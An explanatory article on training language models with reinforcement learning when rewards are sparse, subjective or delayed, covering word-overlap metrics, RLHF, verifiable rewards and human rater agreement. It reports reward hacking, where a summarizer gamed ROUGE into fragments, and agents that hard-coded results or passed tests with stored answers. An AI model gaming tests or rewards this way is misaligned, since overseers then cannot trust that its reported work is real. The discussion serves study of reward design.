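# Training language models on sparse, subjective and delayed feedback

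## Why most language tasks have no score to train on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Much of the early work concerned games and robots. Developers now also use it on language models, the programs behind chatbots, after those models have learned to predict text from large collections of writing. It has worked best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. But people often ask chatbots for advice, a summary or help with a difficult letter. Nobody has a formula for scoring these, so a developer who wants to train on them has to get the score another way.

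### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a rule that gives probabilities to actions in a given situation. The action is the next token, and the situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An episode is one attempt, from the prompt to the end of the answer. The reward is the number that training tries to increase.

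Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy-gradient algorithms. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, reduces them to a single line, which in its most common form reads:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers, and Δθ for the change that training makes to them. π is the policy, a_t is the token it produced at step t, and s_t is the text before that token. The term with ∇ is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely. A_t is the advantage, which is how much better the result was than the average result expected from that point. The update makes the token more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

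Suppose the model writes four answers to one prompt and they receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the 0.9 answer, leaves the 0.5 answer alone and lowers the probability of the other two. In the simpler algorithms, every token of an answer has the same advantage. Subtracting the average makes individual updates less noisy without changing their expected direction. Lambert notes that the noise grows when rewards are sparse, because the samples then score 0 or 1 instead of clustering around a middle value.

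The formula updates the parameters the same way wherever the reward comes from, even if the reward measures the wrong thing.

### Games, where the rules supply the number

In a board game the reward is part of the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a program, AlphaZero, on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The program played against itself, and the rules determined the score of each final position: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training for each of the three games ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions counting repeats, and the rules supplied the outcome for every one without human judgment. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training.

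Video games are similar, though the points arrive along the way. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used the change in the on-screen score after each step as the reward. It still described rewards in reinforcement learning as "frequently sparse, noisy and delayed", since an action may not affect the score until thousands of steps later. So although nobody disputes the points, learning a game can be hard because it is difficult to tell which actions earned them.

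### The lease

In an ordinary request, a tenant pastes a twelve-page lease into a chatbot and asks whether to sign. The model replies in about 600 words that the deposit is normal, but the break clause favours the landlord and the repairs clause is vague, so the tenant should sign only if the landlord amends the break clause. What reward should that answer get?

Most language tasks have no rule that settles the outcome, as the rules of Go do. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* that reinforcement learning has advanced where reference answers or executable tests can settle the outcome. In open-ended tasks, they write, the criteria are often ambiguous and the user leaves them unstated, quality has several dimensions, and an overall reward does not show which part of the output earned it. They studied the writing of small web applications, which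 a developer can at least run to see whether a button works, whereas a tenant has no such way to test advice about a lease before acting on it.

Feedback on the lease answer has three awkward properties.

The feedback is sparse. If a lawyer reads the answer and gives it 7 out of 10, that one number covers all 600 words. Even if the paragraph on the break clause was excellent and the sentence on the deposit was wrong, the update makes both more likely or both less likely. Working out which parts of an episode led to its reward is called the credit assignment problem.

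Feedback can also be sparse because few answers get a score at all. Most tenants read the reply and close the window without rating it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's AI chatbot receive a "love" reaction, which users can add by pressing on a reply. A developer with one score for a long answer needs a way to divide it among the parts, but a developer with no score for most answers needs either more judgments or a way to extend the existing ones to answers that nobody judged.

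Feedback on these tasks is subjective, so competent judges can disagree. One lawyer may treat a lease's break clause as a reason to walk away, while another, who sees the same clause in every lease in that city, would tell the tenant to sign and not worry. Both may be careful, since the right advice may depend on how much risk the tenant can bear, which the lease doesn't state. People disagree even on much smaller questions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people choose the best of four short texts, either for positive tone or as a summary of a post. The researchers shared an understanding of the task and tried to be consistent, and they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the labelers they had hired 38% of the time on tone and 46% on summaries.

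The feedback is also delayed. The tenant signs in March. In October a job offer arrives from another city, and the break clause either costs two months' rent or turns out not to matter. This is the first evidence of whether the advice was good, and it is weak, because bad luck can follow sound advice. Policy-gradient algorithms learn from answers that the model has recently written, but by October the model that advised the tenant may have gone through many updates or been retired.

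Research papers often don't separate sparse feedback from delayed feedback. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the feedback that language models get from their environments as usually both sparse and delayed, and *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) treats "sparse reward" and "delayed feedback" as synonyms, because a score at the end of a text reaches the early tokens late. That usage makes sense inside an episode, but waiting 600 words for a score is a different problem from waiting seven months for an outcome. A developer can shorten the first wait by having someone judge the answer one paragraph at a time, but more judging won't shorten the second. Here, "delayed" therefore means that the consequences appear after the answer has been given and judged, and a single end-of-answer score counts as sparse.

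Each property can occur without the other two:

| Task | Sparse | Subjective | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Go, with a result at the end of each game | yes | no | no |
| Writing a wedding speech while an editor marks every sentence for charm | no | yes | no |
| Forecasting rain for each of the next thirty days, with a rain gauge to settle every forecast | no | no | yes |
| Advising on the lease | yes | yes | yes |

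A Go player has to wait until the game ends for the result, but it is then final and undisputed. A speechwriter gets plenty of feedback immediately, though a different editor would have marked other sentences. Every rain forecast eventually gets its own exact grade. If a supervisor checked only one in a thousand of an arithmetic tutor's short answers, the tutor's feedback would be sparse in the second sense, but neither subjective nor delayed.

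### Word overlap as a reward

For two kinds of text, translations and summaries, researchers in the 2010s did have an automatic score, and they tried training on it. They already used such scores to compare systems. BLEU, the standard one for translation, measures how far the output shares its word sequences with a reference translation:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big)$$

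Here p_n is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, w_n is the weight given to sequences of length n, and BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output instead.

A score that counts the single words a sentence shares with a reference can rank a false sentence above a correct one. If the reference is "The notice period is two months", the false sentence "The notice period is two weeks" shares five of its six words with it, while the correct sentence "Tell the landlord two months before leaving" shares only three of its seven.

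Researchers still had good reasons to try training on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, as Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*. Models at the time learned to predict the next word of a human-written text given the correct earlier words. In use, they had to continue from their own words, including any mistakes, and researchers then graded them on a metric not used in training. Reinforcement learning could close this gap between training and use because it requires only a score for the finished text, not a formula for how that score changes with each word. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), the model wrote a whole sequence and then received its BLEU or ROUGE score as the reward.

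Training on an automatic metric can raise the score without raising human ratings. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), reinforcement learning on a sentence-level form of BLEU raised the English–French BLEU score of eight combined models from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters, who marked 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, gave the translations 4.46 before this step and 4.44 after it. Google's translation team suggested that the sample may have been too small, that the gain may have been too slight for raters to notice, or that BLEU may not match what people perceive as quality. They left the step out of their experiments on Google's own production data.

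*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) gave clearer evidence a year later. It trained a model to summarize news articles with a version of ROUGE as the reward. The model's score on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, rose from 38.30 to 41.16. But when five raters scored each summary for 100 articles from 1 to 10, average readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32. One summary of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Its ROUGE score was 50.00, while a more readable summary from the model without reinforcement learning scored 41.58. This is reward hacking, meaning that training raised the reward in a way its designers did not want. Mixing the ROUGE reward with ordinary next-word prediction partly fixed the problem. Readability rose to 7.04 and relevance to 7.45, with a ROUGE-1 score of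 39.87, still above the original 38.30.

The score could diverge from quality because the two were only weakly related for individual summaries. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) reports correlations of only about 0.26 to 0.32 between human ratings and several versions of BLEU and ROUGE, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The relationship can also weaken as a model improves. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compares metrics with labelers' choices between pairs of summaries. When the summaries came from a model trained to imitate human ones, ROUGE gave the higher score to the labelers' choice 56.9% of the time. Always choosing the longer summary matched the labelers equally often, while labelers agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. When the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback, ROUGE's agreement with labelers was 49.9%, about the rate expected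 by chance.

Quality can also improve while the overlap falls. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) replaced BLEU with BLEURT, a metric that is a trained model. BLEU fell from 30.21 to 28.94 on German–English translation and from 28.81 to 20.75 on Japanese–English. Human judges found that the new translations covered more of the source text, though the gains in adequacy were uneven.

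Word overlap can still be a useful measure. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) re-examined BLEU with modern models, using votes by chatbot users as the standard. Given five reference answers written by other language models, BLEU gave the higher score to the answer the user had preferred 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on human preferences for this purpose, matched the user's preference 76.7% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer matched it 65.1% of the time. Training with BLEU as the reward raised the average score of one 7-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 for training with the reward model.

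Agreement seems to depend largely on the references. With a single reference from a very weak model, it fell to 60.9%, lower than the rule about length achieved. A good reference answer contains somebody's judgment of what to mention and what to leave out, and BLEU measures how close another answer is to that reference. That helps where good references exist and resemble one another. For the lease, someone would first have to write the right advice, and the two lawyers would write different references.

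### What can stand in for a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) largely replaced word overlap. People compare the language model's answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict human judgments and can then score any new answer. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to raise that score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

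RLHF gives the policy a score for every answer, including answers that no person has read, but it does not make the underlying human judgments more reliable. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human comparisons for their summarization models and got what they called "smart copiers", which mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written references. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, but the researchers also suspected that some labelers took a shortcut and judged accuracy by checking for copied sentences.

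A reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality that is wanted, and there are others. For the lease, a program could check a few facts, such as whether the deposit named in the answer matches the one in the document. Lawyers could say which of two answers they prefer. A developer could write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, that gives points for spotting the break clause and for asking how long the tenant means to stay, and have a person or another language model mark each answer against it. The tenant's own reaction is easy to record, but the tenant asked because they could not judge the lease themselves. The developer could also wait to find out how the tenancy went. That outcome is closest to what the tenant cares about, but it arrives too late for most training runs.

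## Deciding what can be checked and what must be judged

A developer who wants to reward the lease answer can first split the desired result into parts and find out what kind of check each one allows, rather than pick one proxy for all of it.

Suppose the rent is €1,200 a month, the deposit is one month's rent and leaving early costs two months' rent. The split might look like this:

| Part of the answer | What it has to match | Who or what scores it |
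|---|---|---|
| The deposit is €1,200 and leaving early costs €2,400 | The figures in the lease, and a multiplication | A program |
| The clauses that the tenant should know about | A list that a lawyer made after reading the lease | A program or a language model that compares the answer with the list |
| Whether to sign, and what the landlord should change first | Nothing that exists yet | A lawyer, or a model that stands in for one |

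Even the first row takes some preparation. Someone has to copy the correct figures from the lease once, and the prompt has to make the model put its own figures where the program can find them. A change of format can make the second row easier to check. If the answer must cite clause numbers, a program can match "clause 14" in the answer to "clause 14" in the lawyer's list without understanding either text. The list still depends on the lawyer's judgment, because the lawyer chose to include the break clause and leave out the rule about bicycles in the hallway.

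The developer then has to combine the parts into one reward. Jin and colleagues did this for their web applications by testing for validity first. An application with the wrong output format or broken source code received 0, and one that would fail when run received 0.1. Only the rest went on to a language model, which assessed them against a list of required functions. Their reward was

$$R = 0.2 + 0.8\,(1 - P)$$

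where P is the total penalty for unmet requirements, capped just below 1. An application with a penalty of 0.25 receives 0.8. Every application that runs therefore scores higher than every one that doesn't, however poor its functions are. For the lease, a similar gate could give 0 to any answer with a wrong figure, but then excellent advice with one slip would score the same as useless advice. That may be right for the cost of leaving early and is surely too harsh for the landlord's postcode.

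### Rewards that a program can compute

A verifiable reward is one that an automatic check computes. In mathematics the check usually compares final answers. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, give the example of finding the value of c for which the circle x² − 10x + y² + 6y + c = 0 has a radius of 1. Completing the square gives (x − 5)² + (y + 3)² = 34 − c, so c is 33. The model writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, and then puts its answer in a marked place. A program compares that answer, a, with the stored reference answer, a*:

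$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ matches } a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the correct answer is 33 and two of four attempts end in it, the average reward is 0.5, so the correct attempts have an advantage of +0.5 and the others −0.5. The check has to accept different ways of writing the same answer, so developers often use algebra software such as SymPy to test whether two expressions are equal. For code, the training program runs the model's code on a set of test cases and gives the reward if the code passes.

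The turning point for this kind of training was DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, four months earlier but had not published its training method. DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. Rules determined the whole reward, with one part for a correct answer or passing code and another for putting the reasoning between the right markers. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek used no reward model at this stage because it expected R1-Zero to exploit one. For the model it released, DeepSeek kept the rules for mathematics, code and logic, and used reward models for general requests, where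 it had no rule to apply.

A check on the final answer ignores how the model got there, so a faulty derivation that happens to end in 33 earns the full reward. Formal proof closes that gap. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a computer checks every step. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had to read the whole proof to know that the steps were sound, but people still have to check that the statement at the top of a formal proof expresses the theorem they meant.

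Tang and colleagues, by contrast, class proofs in ordinary prose as unverifiable, because no reasonably simple automatic procedure can mark them. So whether a program can check the answer to a task, such as proving a theorem, depends partly on the form in which the developer asks for it.

### Passing the test with the wrong program

Software tests cover only the cases someone thought of. A program that calculates when a tenant's two months' notice ends may pass tests for 15 March and 2 June, then fail on 31 December because there is no 31 February. Tests also don't measure whether the next programmer can read the code. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the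 tests, citing poor code quality and broken conventions.

In training, any program that passes the tests earns the same reward, even one that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers. Agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, sometimes do something similar in research. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, found hard-coded results in two of 135 submissions. More tests would catch more of these programs, but a developer who wants readable code still needs someone to read it.

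Checks also reject correct answers. In one set of mathematics problems that Tang and colleagues used, some reference answers were whole statements, such as "x² + (a − 1)x + 1 ≥ 0 for every real x", which a model might correctly write in another form. They estimated that their Sympy checker couldn't verify at least 40% of about 22,000 training examples. When a language model rechecked the test answers that Sympy had marked wrong, measured accuracy rose by about 25%. In training, a correct answer that the checker fails to recognize scores 0, and if other attempts at the problem score 1, the update makes the model less likely to give that correct answer again.

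### Turning an open question into a choice

Some researchers have tried to apply exact checks to tasks that have no exact answer. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave the model a request with two answers, in random order, and asked which was better. For the lease, answer A might be that the tenant should sign only if the landlord amends the break clause, and answer B that the lease looks fine. The model reasons about the two and returns a letter. The reward is 1 if the letter matches the answer that an existing preference dataset marks as better, and 0 otherwise.

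They made about 20,000 such questions and dropped those that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time. Training on the questions alone made the model's replies very short, because each answer was just a letter. To counter this, they added ordinary RLHF, with a weight of 0.1, on a 5% sample of prompts that required a full answer.

On seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing and instruction-following, a model with 14 billion parameters averaged 40.76 after this training, against 37.47 after RLHF alone. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 31.29, against 28.99. Both had previously learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. A model without that background gained only 0.50 points over RLHF. The averages combine scores on very different scales, and one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, accounted for nearly half of the 14-billion-parameter model's gain. The extra preference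 data alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because the same model averaged 33.77 when Zhang and colleagues trained it directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without turning them into questions.

The method moves the judgment into the answer key. A program can verify without error that the model chose A, but A is correct only because somebody preferred it. If the two lawyers disagree about the lease, the answer key contains the opinion of whichever lawyer the dataset's makers asked. A random guess also earns the reward half the time, regardless of the reasoning before it.

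### Rewarding reasoning that makes a known answer likely

Tang and colleagues' algorithm, JEPO, needs a good reference answer but no program that can recognize other good answers. The model writes a chain of thought, and JEPO measures the probability the model then assigns to the reference answer. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable gets a higher reward.

The ideal would be to maximize the probability of the reference answer a* given the prompt x, averaged over all the chains of thought c that the model might write. Samples don't give an unbiased estimate of the update this requires, so JEPO maximizes a quantity that can never exceed it:

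$$\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\big]$$

Here 𝔼 means the average over chains of thought. Suppose a model has only two possible chains, equally likely, and the reference answer has a probability of 0.4 after one and 0.1 after the other. The left side is log 0.25, or −1.39. The right side is the average of −0.92 and −2.30, or −1.61. A tighter version of the method, which samples several chains and averages their probabilities before taking the logarithm, generally worked better.

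For one sampled chain, the update has two terms:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) \;+\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)$$

The first term is the policy-gradient update from the previous section, with the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward. In practice, each chain's reward is compared with the other chains' rewards, so the first chain in the example has an advantage of +1.39 and the second has −1.39. The second term is ordinary imitation, which makes the reference answer more likely after whatever reasoning the model wrote.

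On unseen mathematics problems with short answers, JEPO did about as well as reinforcement learning with the Sympy checker. On the set that Sympy could only partly verify, JEPO did slightly better once the model judge had corrected the marking, and a combination of the two methods seemed to do best overall. Tang and colleagues also trained on written proofs, for which they had no checker. JEPO made the reference proofs for unseen problems more probable than plain imitation did. But they didn't have anyone mark proofs that the model wrote itself, so the result doesn't establish that the model became better at writing proofs.

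JEPO still depends on a reference answer, and it raises the probability of that answer's exact wording, whereas the Sympy checker accepts any equivalent expression. For the lease, JEPO would need a lawyer's reference answer, as the word-overlap scores did, and would then reward any reasoning that leads to that lawyer's conclusion.

### Does progress follow checkability?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse. He explains that under these conditions a neural network can make many updates, each containing a lot of information.

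Wei also points out that preparation can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition. The lawyer's list of clauses does the same for part of the lease. Other tasks take much longer to check than to attempt. His example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but would take years to test. The advice to sign the lease is more like the diet, because it takes longer to check than to give.

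As evidence, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He adds that benchmarks without most of these properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence because it leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the best-known measure of AI progress, has had the same bias. It estimates how long a task models can complete, and has used self-contained software tasks with clear criteria for success.

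Newer tests include open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, write that there is a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They cite an experiment that all three helped to run, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

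The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. But Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR has since found a weakness in judgment too, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

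These results are evidence of a gap. They are weaker evidence that it is growing, because showing that would take repeated measurements of open-ended work. They also don't separate the lack of a check from other possible causes. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had AI reviewers that raised many of the objections human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also exceeded length limits, which a program could have checked. In *Into the Unknown*, where strict scores for whole papers were almost all zero, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate files or records that the instructions required, such as a plan written before the experiments. Agents may struggle with open-ended tasks partly because the tasks are long and have many requirements.

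### Whether the skill carries over

The gap would matter less if training on checkable tasks also improved performance on tasks that can't be checked, and there is some evidence that it can. Tang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with the Sympy checker also improved accuracy on the 40% of test problems that Sympy couldn't verify. Those problems were still close to the checkable ones, though, because they were mathematics problems with right answers.

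Zhang and colleagues' result is broader. Their 14-billion-parameter model trained mostly on choosing between answers, yet it scored 75.65 on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 69.52 after RLHF. However, the model may have carried over the preferences in the answer key more than any skill learned from exact checks. Its starting point is also a reason for caution. Before this training, with the reasoning it had learned from DeepSeek-R1, it averaged 32.66 on the seven benchmarks, while the chat model of the same size without that reasoning averaged 35.39. The two models also differed in other training, so the comparison is only suggestive. Jin and colleagues report that their gains seemed to extend beyond web applications without harming other abilities, but a large part of their reward came from a model's judgment.

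None of these experiments trained a model on mathematics or code alone and then tested it on advice like that in the tenant example. Rewarding correct figures and complete lists of clauses may also improve the advice, but to find out, a developer has to ask someone who can judge it.

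## Collecting human preferences and measuring agreement

In the lease example, a developer could show a lawyer the document, the tenant's question and two answers from the model, and ask which answer is better. The lawyer's choice is a preference. A reward model may need tens of thousands of preferences, usually from paid raters (also called labelers) who never meet the person who wrote the prompt. What the reward model learns depends on which prompts and raters the developer picks and on exactly what the raters decide.

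### Choosing prompts and raters

Prompts should resemble the requests that the model will get in use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected preferences for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions on a test page. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one customer, filtered out personal details, and tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. People rarely gave plain instructions to the models of the time, so labelers wrote some of the prompts used to train the first version.

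The prompts also have to suit the raters. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used Reddit posts only from forums that a general reader could follow. Such a reader can compare two summaries of a post about a relationship ending, but probably not two interpretations of a clause in a lease.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT after testing how well candidates recognized harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. A second group of contractors, who did not take the test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the first. The test doesn't seem to have been needed for agreement, though it may have improved the labels in other ways.

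Training annotators may matter more. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023) reports that trained annotators agreed on how to categorize texts about 79% of the time, compared with about 56% for workers from the crowdsourcing site MTurk. The gap may be narrower for preferences, since comparing advice is a different task from categorizing texts. Training also makes agreement harder to interpret when it includes screening. OpenAI kept only those summary labelers who agreed with its researchers often enough during a paid trial, so their later agreement with the researchers partly reflects that selection.

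### Comparisons, ratings and instructions

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to rate each text from 1 to 10, which in principle gives more information than choosing between texts. But good labelers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted as the model improved and labelers adjusted to the new standard. Careless labelers were also hard to catch, because anyone who kept answering 7 or 8 would look reasonable. Asking labelers to choose the best of four texts avoided most of these problems, and in experiments with artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores.

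A choice between two answers doesn't show how much better the chosen one is. Some researchers also ask raters how strong their preference is, with options such as "slightly better" or "much better", while others show raters two answers together and ask for a separate score for each. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used separate scores in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* because earlier research had found that raters agree most when they see several answers and score each one. This is a reason to consider ratings too, at least when raters can compare answers as they score them.

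Showing labelers more answers at once saves reading time. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. But comparisons from the same ranking aren't independent, because they all reflect one person's view of one prompt. When the researchers shuffled them into the dataset as if they were, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones.

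Instructions settle some trade-offs in advance. Before hiring most of its summary labelers, OpenAI's team compared many summaries, discussed their disagreements and then wrote instructions that ranked fidelity to the post above style. Labelers also had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss.

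What raters are asked to do can change what their preferences measure. InstructGPT's labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared more about those. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who had just checked answers for a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other raters' scores did.

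The developer must also decide whether to allow ties. If two answers to a question about a lease differ only in their greeting, a rater who is forced to choose will pick more or less at random, and that pick will be recorded as a preference. A tie option avoids this, but it also lets a tired rater avoid judging a hard comparison.

### Checking the raters

Giving different raters the same item shows whether they make the same choice. OpenAI's summary labelers got 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool, and the researchers showed labelers the cases on which they disagreed. Fewer projects give the same item to the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did so after three days, with ten people and 75 comparisons of personalized answers. The raters preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases.

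Developers can catch inattentive raters by planting items with an obvious answer. Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with a reply to a different prompt, and raters scored the misplaced reply lower more than 97% of the time. Scale AI, which supplied Ziegler and colleagues' labelers, mixed in comparisons that several trusted labelers had already agreed on and removed people who did badly on them. Such items are deliberately easy, so passing them doesn't prove that someone is good at the hard ones.

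Labelers' standards can also shift over months. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. To check for shifts, OpenAI included comparisons between one fixed model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Labelers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

Stricter filtering of preference data isn't always better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, dropping labels that labelers were less confident about made the reward model less accurate, and dropping the labelers who agreed least with others did not help.

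### Measuring agreement

In *TaP* (2025), people compared pairs of answers to 300 prompts. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets, MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000. Four people compared each pair in MultiPref and could call it a tie, while three to five people scored each answer in HelpSteer2 from 1 to 5.

| Setting | Who agrees with whom | Result |
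|---|---|---|
| Two summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labelers with researchers | 77% |
| | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Answers to customers' requests, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| | Labelers who did not | 77.3% |
| Two answers, *TaP* | Human annotators with one another | nearly 80% |
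| Best of four texts, Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with one another | about 60% |
| MultiPref, Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Raters with one another | weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Raters with one another | weighted kappa 0.389 |

The percentages are hard to compare because luck alone produces more agreement on two options than on four. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

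$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if each rater chose at random but kept the same overall share of each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Two people who each choose the left-hand answer 90% of the time will agree on 82% of pairs by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so an observed rate of 82% would give a kappa of 0.

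If labelers choose each side about equally often, InstructGPT's 72.6% corresponds to (0.726 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.45. The 60% for the best of four texts looks much worse but corresponds to (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.47. Ziegler and colleagues' hired labelers did much worse than the researchers. Pairs of them agreed 38% of the time on tone and 46% on summaries, which gives 0.17 and 0.28. (The paper's main text describes those two percentages as agreement between researchers and labelers, but its detailed breakdown gives 44% and 38% for that.)

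Weighted kappa is for ordered marks, such as a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". With the quadratic weights that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used, it is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared distance between two raters' marks}}{\text{the same average if marks were paired at random}}$$

On a five-point scale, neighbouring marks have a squared distance of 1 and opposite ends have a squared distance of 16. The squared distance between raters was 73% of what random pairing would give in MultiPref and 61% in HelpSteer2, so agreement was low in both datasets. HelpSteer2's makers had left pairs with high disagreement out of the public release, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues put them back.

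### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose every pair has a right answer and each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.726 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.84$$

A reward model that always picked the right answer would match an individual labeler's choice only 84% of the time, so 84% is the highest possible accuracy when individual labels are the standard. InstructGPT's reward models matched the labelers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time and other labelers 69.6% of the time, about 12 to 14 points below that maximum.

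It may be smaller still, because some pairs are harder than others. If everyone agreed on 45.2% of pairs and tossed a coin on the rest, labelers would again agree 72.6% of the time, since half the coin tosses would match. Because coin tosses can't be predicted, the highest possible accuracy would also be 72.6%, which InstructGPT's reward models would already have almost reached. Depending on how difficulty varies across pairs, 72.6% agreement is consistent with any ceiling from 72.6% to 84%.

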